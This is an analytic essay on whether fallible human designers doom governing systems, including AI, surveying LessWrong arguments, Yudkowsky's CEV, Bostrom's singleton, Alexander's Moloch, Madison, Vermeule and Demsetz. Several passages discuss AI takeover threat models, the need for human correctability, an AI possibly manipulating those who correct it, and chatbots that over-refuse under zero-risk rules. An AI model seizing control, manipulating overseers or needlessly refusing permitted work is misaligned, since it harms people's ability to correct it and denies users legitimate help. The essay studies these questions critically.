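# Does flawed human design doom the governing systems people build?

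## What the argument says

People make mistakes, and people design the systems that govern them, including constitutions, courts, planning ministries, and lately AI systems that companies and states trust with decisions. Some writers conclude that fallible designers will leave errors in the design, and that if the design governs enough of life for long enough, one of those errors will ruin everybody who lives under it. They direct this argument especially at thinkers who hope for one coherent system to govern everything. Some of those thinkers are rationalists, members of the community that grew up around the website LessWrong. (In the older sense, a rationalist is someone who would order society by reason alone.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, once proposed, for example, that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

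Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are flawed. They know too little, reason badly and look after themselves.
2. What people design inherits their flaws and cannot be better than they are.
3. A flaw in a system that governs everything leads, sooner or later, to catastrophe.
4. So every designed governing system ends in catastrophe.

Hardly anyone disputes that people are flawed. Premise 2, the inheritance premise, contains two claims: that some of the designers' errors will end up in the design, and that the design cannot surpass the designers. The first can be true when the second is false. A pocket calculator may contain a bug its engineers left in it and still multiply better than they do. Whether something similar is true of a government is a harder question. The first claim, which is weaker, is enough for the argument because premise 3 requires only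 one surviving error.

Premise 3 has an unstated condition, that nobody finds and repairs the flaw in time. It also covers only a system that governs everything, while the conclusion in line 4 covers every designed governing system, including town councils. That wider conclusion follows only if flaws are just as deadly in small systems, whose subjects can move away or copy a neighbour's better rules.

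### Flaw, failure and catastrophe

People use several of these words interchangeably in ordinary speech, and an everyday example helps to separate them. Gall (1975), in *Systemantics*, a half-comic book on how organisations go wrong, discusses a town's garbage collection. The town's rules for it are a small governing system, meaning a set of rules or an agent that makes and enforces decisions binding on many people. Gall imagines the collectors bargaining for narrower and narrower definitions of garbage, until they won't take even a properly wrapped bag unless it is in a regulation can.

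The rule that lets them do so is a flaw, a respect in which the system differs from what its designers would want if they understood its effects. The flaw exists even in a week when every bag is in the right can. A failure is a particular event, such as when the bags stay on the kerb on Tuesday and a resident dumps them along the highway that night. If the dumped waste then poisoned the reservoir and killed a large part of the town, which goes well beyond Gall, that would be a catastrophe, a failure that kills on a mass scale or does irreversible harm. If the council notices the dumping and rewrites the definition of garbage before anyone falls ill, it has made a correction.

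A town can live for decades with a bad rule and a missed collection every winter. Evidence that a system is flawed or keeps failing is therefore not yet evidence that it will end in catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim.

### Two texts that argue this way

A short post on LessWrong applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do nearly any intellectual work that a person can. The author argues from five premises: (1) building an aligned AGI, one that acts as people intend, is a large engineering task; (2) humans have never finished a large engineering task without at least one mistake; (3) an AGI with even one mistake in its alignment is unaligned; (4) an unaligned AGI will eventually do something that harms humanity's prospects of survival; and (5) humans want to survive. The author concludes that humans ought not to build an AGI until one of these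 premises changes.

The author argues that this project will contain a mistake because every big project so far has had one. The author does not mention designers passing on their defects. The conclusion is also advice not to build it yet, whereas the general argument ends in a prediction.

The author asked readers which weakness mattered most. One picked the premise that a single mistake is enough, noting that deep-learning systems are notorious for working despite mistakes in them and that other branches of engineering do not equate one mistake with failure. The reader acknowledged that people still dispute whether human values are so fragile that getting them 0.1% wrong would forfeit 99.9% of the value of the future. The author agreed that the single-mistake premise looked the weakest and tried to work out how much alignment would be enough. To have an even chance of surviving ten years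 alongside a superintelligent AI, humanity would need the AI to get through each day without a fatal failure with probability *p*, where *p* raised to the power 3,652.5 (the number of days) equals 0.5. That gives *p* ≈ 0.99981, or a risk of roughly 1 in 5,300 per day. The calculation uses the same risk for every day, so it leaves out anything people might learn during the ten years that would make later days safer.

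Another reader thought the track record was ill-defined. Launching satellites, taken as a project of the last century, involved mistakes, but the launch of one particular satellite mostly did not. Engineers might likewise make and fix their mistakes in a prerequisite project, before the final AGI exists. The author offered to amend the premise to say that humans have never completed a large engineering task without a mistake *on the first attempt*. The argument then depends on there being only one attempt, so it concerns only mistakes that nobody can correct. A further reply, crediting Yudkowsky, argued that humanity gets only one attempt because aligned minds are a very small target and a miss kills everyone. The author agreed, and allowed that several tries, for example inside a perfectly secure simulation, would give people a chance.

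(One more reader objected that the post weighs the risks of AGI and leaves out the benefits, such as protection against other threats to human survival. That counts against the advice. It leaves the prediction where it was.)

The post does not rely on the inheritance premise, but *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) states it almost word for word. The paper proposes building AI systems on the model of a well-run economy. At present, developers mostly align a language model by having people rank its outputs and then training it towards the preferred ones. Chai, of Shanghai Sanda University, compares this to a city with no property rights or traffic laws, where order depends on a policeman at every transaction. Chai would instead divide the AI into modules that compete for computing resources, under rules that leave a module worse off if it misbehaves.

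Somebody has to write those rules. A designer who prizes novelty may unconsciously favour the module that explores new ideas, and one who prizes safety may strengthen the rule-keeping module until the whole system is too rigid to adapt. "The institution cannot be better than its designers, and its designers are imperfect," Chai writes. Chai supports this claim only with these hypothetical designers and two familiar figures from human government, the legislator who writes loopholes for constituents and the regulator captured by the firms it regulates. These examples illustrate how a designer's defect gets into a design, but they don't establish the stronger claim that a design cannot surpass its designer.

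Chai lists two further causes of failure that don't come from the designers' vices. The first is that competing parts can settle into a stable arrangement that serves nobody well. For instance, the modules might all end up giving bland, noncommittal answers because those put them at the least disadvantage. The second is that circumstances change, as in Chai's example of the 2008 financial crisis, when market institutions had not adapted to securitisation, derivatives and shadow banking. These causes strengthen the case for doom in one respect, since even a designer without faults could end up with a faulty system.

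Chai also calls the quest for a perfect institution dangerous in itself, and the paper's last lines suggest this is because people who believe they have achieved perfect alignment will stop watching. The paper's answer to imperfection is to "design for correctability, not for correctness." Human monitors must be able to see what state the system is in, any drift must produce signals they can detect, and the system must move in the intended direction when they adjust it. Chai expects even a sophisticated design to drift out of bounds eventually without human oversight. Chai accepts that people are flawed and that institutions inherit their flaws, but comes near premise 3 only for a system that nobody supervises.

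### Gall and Madison on where the trouble lies

Gall, an American paediatrician, was pessimistic about systems but did not blame the people in them. His book begins with a colleague, "Jones", who was studying mental retardation in a small state home when the subject became fashionable. Jones joined a large federal project with ample funds. Within three months his own research had stopped, and a dozen other professionals on the staff had fared no better. Gall found that the staff were competent and hardworking and that the administrators knew their business. He observes that reformers all believe their own system would work if everyone adopted it. He places the fault "in systems as such".

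If Gall is right, even flawless designers would do no better. According to his axioms, a large system runs most of the time in "failure mode", with some of its parts not working. Better components only postpone the trouble, because the system outgrows them. A complex system designed from scratch never works, and any complex system that does work grew out of a simple one that worked. Laetus in Praesens' *Why Systems Fail and Problems Sprout Anew* (1980), a review of Gall's book, applies these axioms to world government. Systems develop goals of their own as soon as they exist, and larger systems have more scope for unexpected failure. The reviewer takes both as reasons to worry about plans for a world government to solve problems that nations could not.

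Gall's evidence for his axioms is mostly stories, and the Library of Congress catalogued the book under "anecdotes, facetiae, satire". His "diligent search" for a system that worked from scratch yields two candidates, the League of Nations ("No") and the United Nations ("Hardly"). He grants that some complex systems do function, and that he does not know how a simple working system turns into a complex one. Systems can also be in failure mode without causing catastrophe. Some of the garbage still gets collected, and Gall finds that hopelessly incompetent, even insane, monarchs reigned for decades with results indistinguishable from those of the wisest kings. His account of the pyramids comes closer to supporting the argument for doom. The pharaoh Snofru's pyramid collapsed. His son Cheops avoided the error and built one that stood, but the builders missed the flaw in the policy of building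 pyramids, and by Gall's account the strain brought down the Egyptian state.

James Madison had no higher opinion of human nature but drew the opposite lesson. In *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed United States Constitution, he wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence suggests that Madison wrote it.) Since those who govern are not angels either, the designer has to enable the government to control the governed and then "oblige it to controul itself".

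Madison relies on rival interests to make up for what he calls "the defect of better motives". "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he writes. The members of each department of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. Each officeholder should have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the others. Because the legislature tends to dominate in a republic, he divides it into two houses elected in different ways. The federal government and the states also check each other.

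The essay therefore directly challenges the stronger half of the inheritance premise, arguing that self-interested people, suitably arranged, will produce better government than any of them would alone. Madison was defending a design that had not yet been tried, so he could explain the mechanism but not report how well it worked. He also conceded that the choice of judges has to depart from the principle, and that a president with an absolute veto might use it too timidly on ordinary occasions and treacherously on extraordinary ones.

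Another passage gives more support to people who distrust a single supreme authority. Madison says a society can protect a minority from an unjust majority by setting up a power independent of itself, or by containing so many different interests that an unjust majority rarely forms. He calls the independent power "but a precarious security" because it may side with the majority or turn on both parties. Anyone who wants one agency above everyone has to answer that objection, which applies even if the agency's designers made no mistakes.

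The framers expected their work to have flaws. The Bulwark's *America's Imperfect Founding* quotes a line from the founding period, "I never expect to see a perfect work from imperfect man," and contrasts it with present-day politicians who resist teaching about a flawed founding. One flaw surfaced quickly. The Constitution did not provide for separate electoral votes for president and vice-president, and in 1800 Thomas Jefferson and his running mate Aaron Burr received the same number, which threw the election into the House of Representatives. The Twelfth Amendment separated the votes a few years later.

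Slavery fits these terms less comfortably. The Bulwark says that calling it a flaw is "a colossal understatement", and by the definitions above it was a catastrophe, because nobody could give the enslaved their lives back. But it was hardly an oversight, since Madison himself denounced slavery at the Constitutional Convention and the delegates still agreed to a document that protected it. An argument about designers' mistakes can leave out harms that designers knowingly accept.

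### Which evidence bears on which premise

All sides agree that people are flawed, so evidence of human folly does little to settle the dispute. The inheritance premise is easier to test. Mathematicians can establish whether, and under what conditions, people can build a reliable whole from unreliable parts, as Madison hoped to do with ambitious men. Experiments in which people choose their own rules can show whether a group with ordinary failings picks rules that improve its members' behavior. Researchers can also compare an AI system directly with the people who built it.

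Premise 3 calls for other kinds of evidence. Logic and probability determine what "sooner or later" implies, which depends on whether the risk stays constant, as in the LessWrong author's calculation, or falls as people learn. Readers of that post disagreed about whether a slightly wrong goal leads to a small loss or a nearly total one, and work on optimisation addresses that question. Records of constitutions, states and hazardous technologies show how often failures and catastrophes occur, provided researchers count the two separately.

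Case histories of designed institutions bear on both premises, because historians can sometimes determine whether a disaster began with a designer's error and who, if anyone, could have corrected it. Incidents with AI systems can also help when investigators can establish whether the operators noticed the fault in time.

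## Why some rationalist thinkers want one coherent governing system

Three texts, from 2004, 2005 and 2014, set out the hope for a single coherent governing system most fully, and none of them rests on a high opinion of people. These thinkers expected programmers to hold mistaken beliefs, states to race each other into danger, and competitors to sacrifice things they all value. They would therefore accept that people are flawed, but they disagree with the pessimists about the remedy.

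### Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is his request for box A, from his volition, which is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this distinction to humanity. A powerful AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

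Yudkowsky did not want people to override their friends' choices based on guesses about their deeper wishes. Humans guess these wishes badly and like to meddle, so if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should accept the friend's decision. An AI might guess better, and he proposed three measures of how far to trust its guesses. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when a man would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is today.

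The measures matter most where people want incompatible things. Coherence in this scheme means strong agreement among many people's clear and predictable wishes, without strong opposition, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI leaves the options open. If human wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

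People often asked Yudkowsky how the procedure would make everyone's wishes agree. He answered that "the dynamic doesn't force anything" and that humanity might want nothing coherent. He did expect some agreement, because many disputes are about facts and better information would resolve them. He also expected the hatreds of feuding groups to cancel out, since each group hates a different enemy, and the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King to add up. If that wasn't enough, he would let the programmers look for a version of the procedure that did produce a coherent answer, provided they tried only a few versions and somebody checked the result.

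Yudkowsky built the scheme on the assumption that its designers were probably wrong. He complained that other people who wrote about the morality of AI each had a short list of principles to program in and no plan for discovering that the list was mistaken. He imagines a team of al-Qaeda programmers who fear their own errors, and asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. But they might get him to distrust his present self, work out what he would think if he knew more, and include the whole world in the calculation. Yudkowsky then takes that advice himself. The programmers need only a first version good enough to work out what humanity would want in its place, which could be another procedure, a constitution or no AI at all.

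This weakens the inheritance premise but doesn't refute it. The first version still has to be good enough, and Yudkowsky conceded that different starting definitions of what people want might settle into different final ones, each best by its own standard. He also conceded that 80% of humanity might prove selfish on reflection and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" but declined to rule it out with a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Instead he considered a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. Until the final launch, the programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it. After the launch they have no special role, so any later correction has to come from within the system.

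Within two days of writing the essay, he changed his mind about the rules for handling conflict. He now feared that a duty to compromise would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, and suggested letting a "sufficiently strong win" rewrite the whole procedure. That would make it easier to escape the programmers' errors, but also to override a minority. He also thought of CEV as "emergency first aid", a temporary measure that would give way to direct voting as people grew wiser, and acknowledged that he might scrap the idea in 2005. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: it would be very hard to program, and human values may not converge.

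### A single agency at the top

An AI running CEV might bring about what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would also qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even counts a moral code if it spreads everywhere, its followers enforce it, and it prescribes enough to coordinate what the world does.

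A singleton could leave most of life alone. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, whose citizens pursue unrelated goals, and suggests that a machine in this role might be almost undetectable from day to day. In an early mailing-list message, he wrote that one aim a singleton could adopt was to let people pursue their own goals without coercion. Critics of "one system for everything" sometimes overlook that a single system at the top can allow a great deal of variety underneath.

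He considers such an order mainly because independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems. Each state in an arms race would be safer if they all stopped, but none can safely stop alone. Space colonists might use up the resources of the cosmos in their hurry to claim them, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts if there is no singleton. Whoever first gets a decisive technology could use it against everybody else. Evolution might favour descendants whose lives we would find horrible, unless someone deliberately changed which traits succeed.

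Bostrom is equally definite about the danger of a singleton, where "all the eggs are in one basket." When one state ruins itself today, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and its reformers can point to neighbours who live better. None of these protections would work against a bad singleton, although a good one could keep a range of different societies inside itself as insurance. He also thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every challenge. That stability would preserve a bad outcome as well as a good one. Of the three texts, Bostrom's comes nearest to granting the pessimists' third premise, that a flaw in a system that governs everything leads to catastrophe, but it does so only for singletons that go bad and can no longer correct themselves.

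Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because political units have grown over history, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. He was more guarded about endorsing this outcome, saying that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral".

### Alexander's case against competition

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with many readers on LessWrong, makes a more passionate case in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He uses Moloch, the god to whom ancient peoples supposedly sacrificed their children, as a name for competition that leaves every competitor worse off.

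In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen such traps in the essay. One is the dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the runner-up must also pay his bid. If one bidder has offered 99 cents and a rival offers a dollar, the first does better to bid $1.01 and lose one cent than to stop and lose 99. The rival then faces the same choice, and both may end up paying far more than a dollar. In another trap, fishermen would all gain if everyone used a filter, but they can't punish anyone who doesn't. In a third, rats breed until food is so scarce that only those who do nothing except eat and compete leave descendants.

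In each of these traps, someone gains an edge by giving up something everyone values. The others must then give it up to keep pace, and they all end up level again without it. Alexander says spare resources, physical limits and people's ability to coordinate hold this process back, but he expects technology to weaken these restraints. The only lasting remedy he sees is to install "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He would like the Gardener to be human, or at least something that gets along with humans.

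The fourteen cases make it plausible that competition can destroy what the competitors value, but they don't establish that only a universal gardener can stop it. Alexander counts coordination among the brakes, and Zvi denies in his title that Moloch has won. Readers who take Zvi's side point out that most governments are corrupt only within limits, and that scientists have cooperated to improve poor statistical practices even though the competition for publications rewarded them. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger argues that Alexander seems to treat people as 100% selfish, and that lowering the figure to 95% would be enough to let niceness win. This argument works better for the fishermen, who can decide to act on a little goodwill, than for the rats, because if the kinder rats starve, their kindness disappears from the population however common it was at first.

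Even a ruler at the top might not escape the competition. One argument for monarchy is that a king has already won every contest, so nothing pushes him to sacrifice his values. A LessWrong reader objected that kings depend on generals and bureaucrats and must constantly compete to avoid being replaced by them.

Decision theory gives rationalists another reason to value coherence, because incoherent choices can be self-defeating. Suppose a man prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one he prefers. A trader can sell him three swaps that leave him with his original fruit and three pennies poorer. As Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list, any set of decisions that obeys certain consistency axioms can be summarised as maximising expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

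Those axioms concern one agent. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. If Ann ranks three plans A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Carol ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles are an understandable reason to want one agency that decides coherently for everyone. But a world that sometimes reverses its decisions may still fare better than one whose single agency consistently pursues a mistake, and the axioms don't determine which is worse.

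### Does the hope assume that everyone will agree?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, think this tradition depends on an assumption that its members seldom state. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the claim that with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, rational agents would converge on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, though they present the opinions as their own. They see the assumption in much of the writing on AI alignment, particularly on LessWrong, and cite CEV as an example. They doubt the axiom and also think it is optional, like Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry.

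Leibo and colleagues borrow two terms from Alexander to describe the difference. A *mistake theorist* attributes social disagreements to errors of fact or reasoning that better thinking would remove. A *conflict theorist* expects many of them to last because people's interests and values differ. Leibo and colleagues associate CEV with mistake theory and their own work with a version of conflict theory. They note that some people think fairness means equal shares, while others would distribute by need, effort or rank, and they cite research in which disagreements persist despite more education and information. They argue that people can't safely expect agreement even about facts, since societies also differ over what counts as evidence. But they later distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from disputes that it won't. This concession brings them closer to Yudkowsky, who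 also expected knowledge to settle only some disputes.

In their view, conventions and institutions hold a diverse society together without the need for shared values. For example, drivers with different destinations obey the same traffic laws, and a litigant accepts an unfavourable ruling because she accepts the court. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt.

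Leibo and colleagues would build AI in the same way, with many specialised systems suited to different settings. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant that helps comedians write but unacceptable from one that handles technical support. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and the systems would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would each have some authority over the systems. Leibo and colleagues see the fundamental risk as one entity or tight coalition gaining overwhelming power, which is close to what Bostrom considers a possible cure.

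Leibo and colleagues don't dismiss Alexander's problem. Countries and companies may each wait for others to pay for AI safety, or may benefit from an agreement without contributing, so they want institutions that reward contributions and punish free riders. They are less clear about what happens if a powerful AI manipulates the people who are supposed to correct it. They propose designing decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but don't say how to do it. One of their own examples also fits poorly with the quilt. They cite the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States to show that state power can make people obey a law they dislike. In that case, a higher authority overruled some of the patches, and most people now think it was right to do so.

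One LessWrong reader found the paper's picture of its opponents strange. The reader replied that rationalists treat values as free parameters that can differ from person to person, and that few of them are trying to make people agree. The reader added that CEV acts where human values cohere and does not impose coherence "out of nowhere". Yudkowsky's original essay largely supports this reader. He allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent, and thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of morality exists. Still, he gave people's idealised wishes priority over the ones they express and treated part of their disagreement as error, so the mistake-theory label fits him better than the axiom does.

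One of the authors answered that values are not fixed inputs, because conventions, norms and institutions produce them. People struggle to tell which of their values are local and which are common to all cultures, since they punish violations of both in the same way. AI researchers who looked for where human values agree would be measuring agreement as their own culture understands it. To someone from another culture, the result would look the same as imposed coherence. The author accepted that this objection applies to attempts to put CEV into practice and not to the abstract idea, but added that an abstract idea does nothing until someone puts it into practice.

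This is a narrower and more convincing version of the inheritance premise. CEV is supposed to correct for its designers' biases, yet the designers have to build the tool that detects those biases. But the quilt needs designers too, because someone has to decide which communities may set rules and which of their practices the rest of society will forbid. Another LessWrong reader pressed this point, arguing that some things are simply atrocities and that one should oppose communities that consider them essential to their culture, not compromise with them.

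Other readers thought the dispute had moved on since 2004. One quoted a later list in which Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that completed a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He no longer asked for exact human values, only for some chance of survivors. A reader who expected superhuman AI before 2028 complained that advice on making chatbots polite in their contexts was beside the point. The author replied that people are giving AI systems more and more authority to make decisions, and that inappropriate behaviour will do more harm as that authority grows.

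### Keeping many centres of power

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with advanced technology, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann begin with Madison's remark about men and angels and apply it to machines. They argue that civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence, which can solve far more problems than any individual and has no single goal. People generally enter voluntary exchanges only when they expect to gain, so these exchanges tend, though imperfectly, to make someone better off and no one worse off. Over thousands of years, laws and norms have made this cooperation more elaborate. They want to strengthen and defend this process because they doubt that any goal a designer could specify would serve people better.

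Peterson and colleagues' main argument against a single ruling AI starts from its supporters' assumption that engineers can control what the first superhuman AI wants. If they can, they can also prevent it from taking over. They could then give many people the technology, so that numerous AI systems served different people and checked one another. A takeover by a well-meaning AI would at best produce a benevolent dictator. Citing Karl Popper, Peterson and colleagues say that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler.

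Alexander's fishermen are a difficulty for this view. Each may deal voluntarily with his customers and still spoil the water for the others, and nobody outside the deal can veto it. The word "imperfectly" has to include harms like this. Peterson and colleagues run into the same difficulty with weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. Countries could agree to deploy a shared defence at the same moment, but each would fear that another might strike first, and Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer". Their proposed defence is a network of automatic watchers that monitor one another and act at once against any that malfunction. They say this network would maintain an effective monopoly of force. An arrangement that nobody could defy might well be a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition, even though no person or machine would be in charge of it.

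*God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in *Palladium*, goes further and denies that a singleton could hold together. The writer argues that minds and states are only partly unified, and mostly when they are working against outside resistance, which a power without rivals would lack. Its agencies, armies and cities would compete for autonomy even if they agreed on ultimate values, because their practical interests would still clash. Its values would also shift. Eighteenth-century Americans knew what they meant by liberty, but their success changed the world that gave the word its meaning, and AI would speed up such changes.

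Palladium's writer also finds support in mathematics. For twenty years, Yudkowsky's research institute looked for designs of agents that could provably keep their goals while improving themselves. The work ran into results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The writer takes this as a sign that stable rational agency may be impossible. The theorems do limit what a system can prove about itself, but they don't show that a government must break up. Engineers trust bridges without a proof of that kind. A singleton also doesn't have to be one undivided mind, since Bostrom allows it to contain as many independent agents as a democracy does.

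If Palladium's writer is nonetheless right, no singleton would be permanent. That would remove both Bostrom's fear of an everlasting bad one and the hope of an everlasting good one. The writer expects endless struggle instead and suggests, on openly theological grounds, that the struggle may be good. Readers without that faith have less reason for comfort, because a war between the fragments of a very powerful system could itself be a catastrophe.

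### An older rationalism, and how common the new hope is

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott attacked an older form of rationalism than LessWrong's in his essay *Rationalism in Politics* (1947). He distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. For example, a cook can learn recipes from a book but gains practical knowledge by working beside another cook. Oakeshott's rationalist trusts only technical knowledge, so he treats politics as a series of problems, each with a perfect solution that ought to apply everywhere.

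Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) resembles the rationalism Oakeshott criticised, because it hopes for a general method that doesn't depend on any particular tradition. But Yudkowsky refused to write the rules himself. He thought that human psychology contains hundreds of drives that no list of principles captures, and he wanted the AI to learn them from people's minds. This comes close to conceding Oakeshott's point that practical knowledge can't be reduced to rules, though the procedure for learning the drives would still be a technique devised by a few programmers. Oakeshott also criticised designed decentralisation. He wrote of Friedrich Hayek, the economist who opposed central planning, that a plan to resist all planning belongs to the same style of politics. One could say the same of a set of design principles for a patchwork society.

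Critics are right that some rationalist thinkers favor a single governing system, but the tendency is narrower than they often suggest. Yudkowsky wanted a temporary arrangement that humanity could vote to replace. Bostrom forecast such a system and attached a warning. Alexander did call for a gardener over the entire universe, but in the same year he published another essay, on an imaginary archipelago where people who disagree can each found an island with its own laws. Even that scheme, his most pluralist, has a single central government, though it does little beyond keeping the islands from attacking one another and guaranteeing that anyone can leave.

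Others close to the community disagree more sharply. Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed, argued against him in 2008 that AI would probably improve gradually in many places at once, without leaving one system in control. Zvi's post and the objection that CEV imposes nothing both appeared on LessWrong. Nobody seems to have surveyed rationalists on whether they want a single governing system, so these texts show that the view exists in the community but not what share of its members hold it.

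## Whether doom follows from imperfection

Anyone who argues against rationalists' hope for a single governing system has to get from "this system has flaws" to "this system will end in catastrophe". Logicians test such a step by looking for a case of the same form in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. If they find one, the step doesn't hold in general, and anyone who relies on it needs a further premise.

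### Faulty parts and faulty wholes

The fallacy of composition is the assumption that a whole must share the properties of its parts. Nobody can see a single atom of a cat with the naked eye, but it doesn't follow that the cat is invisible. Anyone who argues for doom risks this mistake twice, first in inferring flawed institutions from flawed people and then in inferring a ruinous government from flawed institutions.

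In *Second-Best Democracy*, the Harvard law professor Vermeule (2006) found the mistake in the legal scholar Sanford Levinson's critique of the United States Constitution. Levinson had examined the national institutions one by one and condemned each as undemocratic because none reliably does what a current majority of Americans wants. Vermeule replied that Levinson could be right about every institution and still wrong about the whole, because the defects may partly cancel out.

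Vermeule's main example concerns two defects on Levinson's list. A new policy has to get past the House, the Senate, the president's veto and the courts, so old laws tend to survive even when most voters want to change them. Levinson also thinks the president has too much power. But much of that power grew during the New Deal as a remedy for the deadlock. Congress passes a broad, vague statute, executive agencies fill in the rules, and a new administration can revise them without going through all four stages again. Vermeule argues that, by Levinson's own standard, a country with both defects is better off than a country with only one.

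Defects can also offset each other by favouring different groups. The Senate favours small states, the Electoral College favours groups with influence in battleground states, the agencies favour whoever can organise to lobby them, and the Supreme Court favours legal elites. No group gets its way everywhere, so they all have to bargain. Vermeule compares them to feudal lords. Having none would be best, but many who restrain one another are better than one or a few. This resembles Madison's plan to set ambition against ambition, except that Vermeule doesn't claim anybody planned it.

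Vermeule calls these possibilities speculative, and they concern how democratic a country is, not whether it will survive. His reasoning also implies that reforms that might each look like an improvement could be dangerous together. Suppose reformers abolished the Senate and elected Congress by proportional representation, which gives parties seats according to their share of the vote, but left a powerful president in place. Proportional representation tends to produce many small parties, so the president would no longer face one strong opposition party, and Vermeule thinks dictatorship would become a real worry. The evidence comes mostly from Latin American democracies that were often shaky in other ways. Since flaws can cancel out and sound parts can combine badly, inferring either doom or safety from the parts alone commits the fallacy of composition.

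### Compared with what?

The economist Harold Demsetz would have asked anyone who accepts all this but still thinks a flawed design is a bad bet what the alternative is. In a 1969 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he complained that economists were comparing "an ideal norm" with an existing "imperfect" institution and judging the institution a failure whenever they found a gap. He called this the nirvana approach and wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) reprints his names for the three fallacies the approach encourages: "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "the people could be different".

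Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, explains three fallacies through Demsetz's dispute with Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in research because it is risky, so the government or another body outside the market should pay for it. Demsetz answered that examining only private firms cannot show whether the government would do better, and that assuming it would is the greener-grass fallacy. People commit the free-lunch fallacy when they ignore what it would cost to reach the ideal, and the third when they blame an institution for faults that any institution run by actual people would have.

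The same reply applies to pessimists about design. Customs, markets and rivalries between armed states also depend on fallible people, and nobody designed them as a whole or checked them for errors. If human fallibility is enough reason to reject a planned order, it is enough to reject an unplanned one too, so it can't be the reason for preferring either. But the reply also applies to Alexander, who describes at length how competition goes wrong and concludes that the universe needs a gardener, but gives less attention to the mistakes a gardener could make.

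Zhang finds the nirvana approach in proposals for regulating AI. For example, some people demand human oversight because machines make errors, without asking whether the human overseers make fewer. China's interim rules on generative AI hold providers to what Zhang regards as an unattainable standard of zero risk, which could lead them to build chatbots that mostly apologise and refuse. Zhang wants regulators to compare a world with AI to the actual world, where people live well enough among many risks.

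Demsetz's advice is good for a biased hiring program, because people can live with the program for a while, measure the bias and change it. It is less useful for a hazard that leaves nobody to make the change. A fair comparison might even favour the pessimist, if two orders were equally flawed but people could recover from the failures of only one. The advice is also about how to choose an order, so it doesn't refute a prediction of doom, because every available order might be doomed.

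In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) objects to the prediction itself. The usual argument that AI could end humanity has three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to specify good ones or install them reliably; and such systems would be able to take control of the future. Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations also pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the values of humanity, and one that cared only about revenue might harm society badly. Large corporations can also do things far beyond any individual. Yet hardly anyone concludes that corporations will exterminate us.

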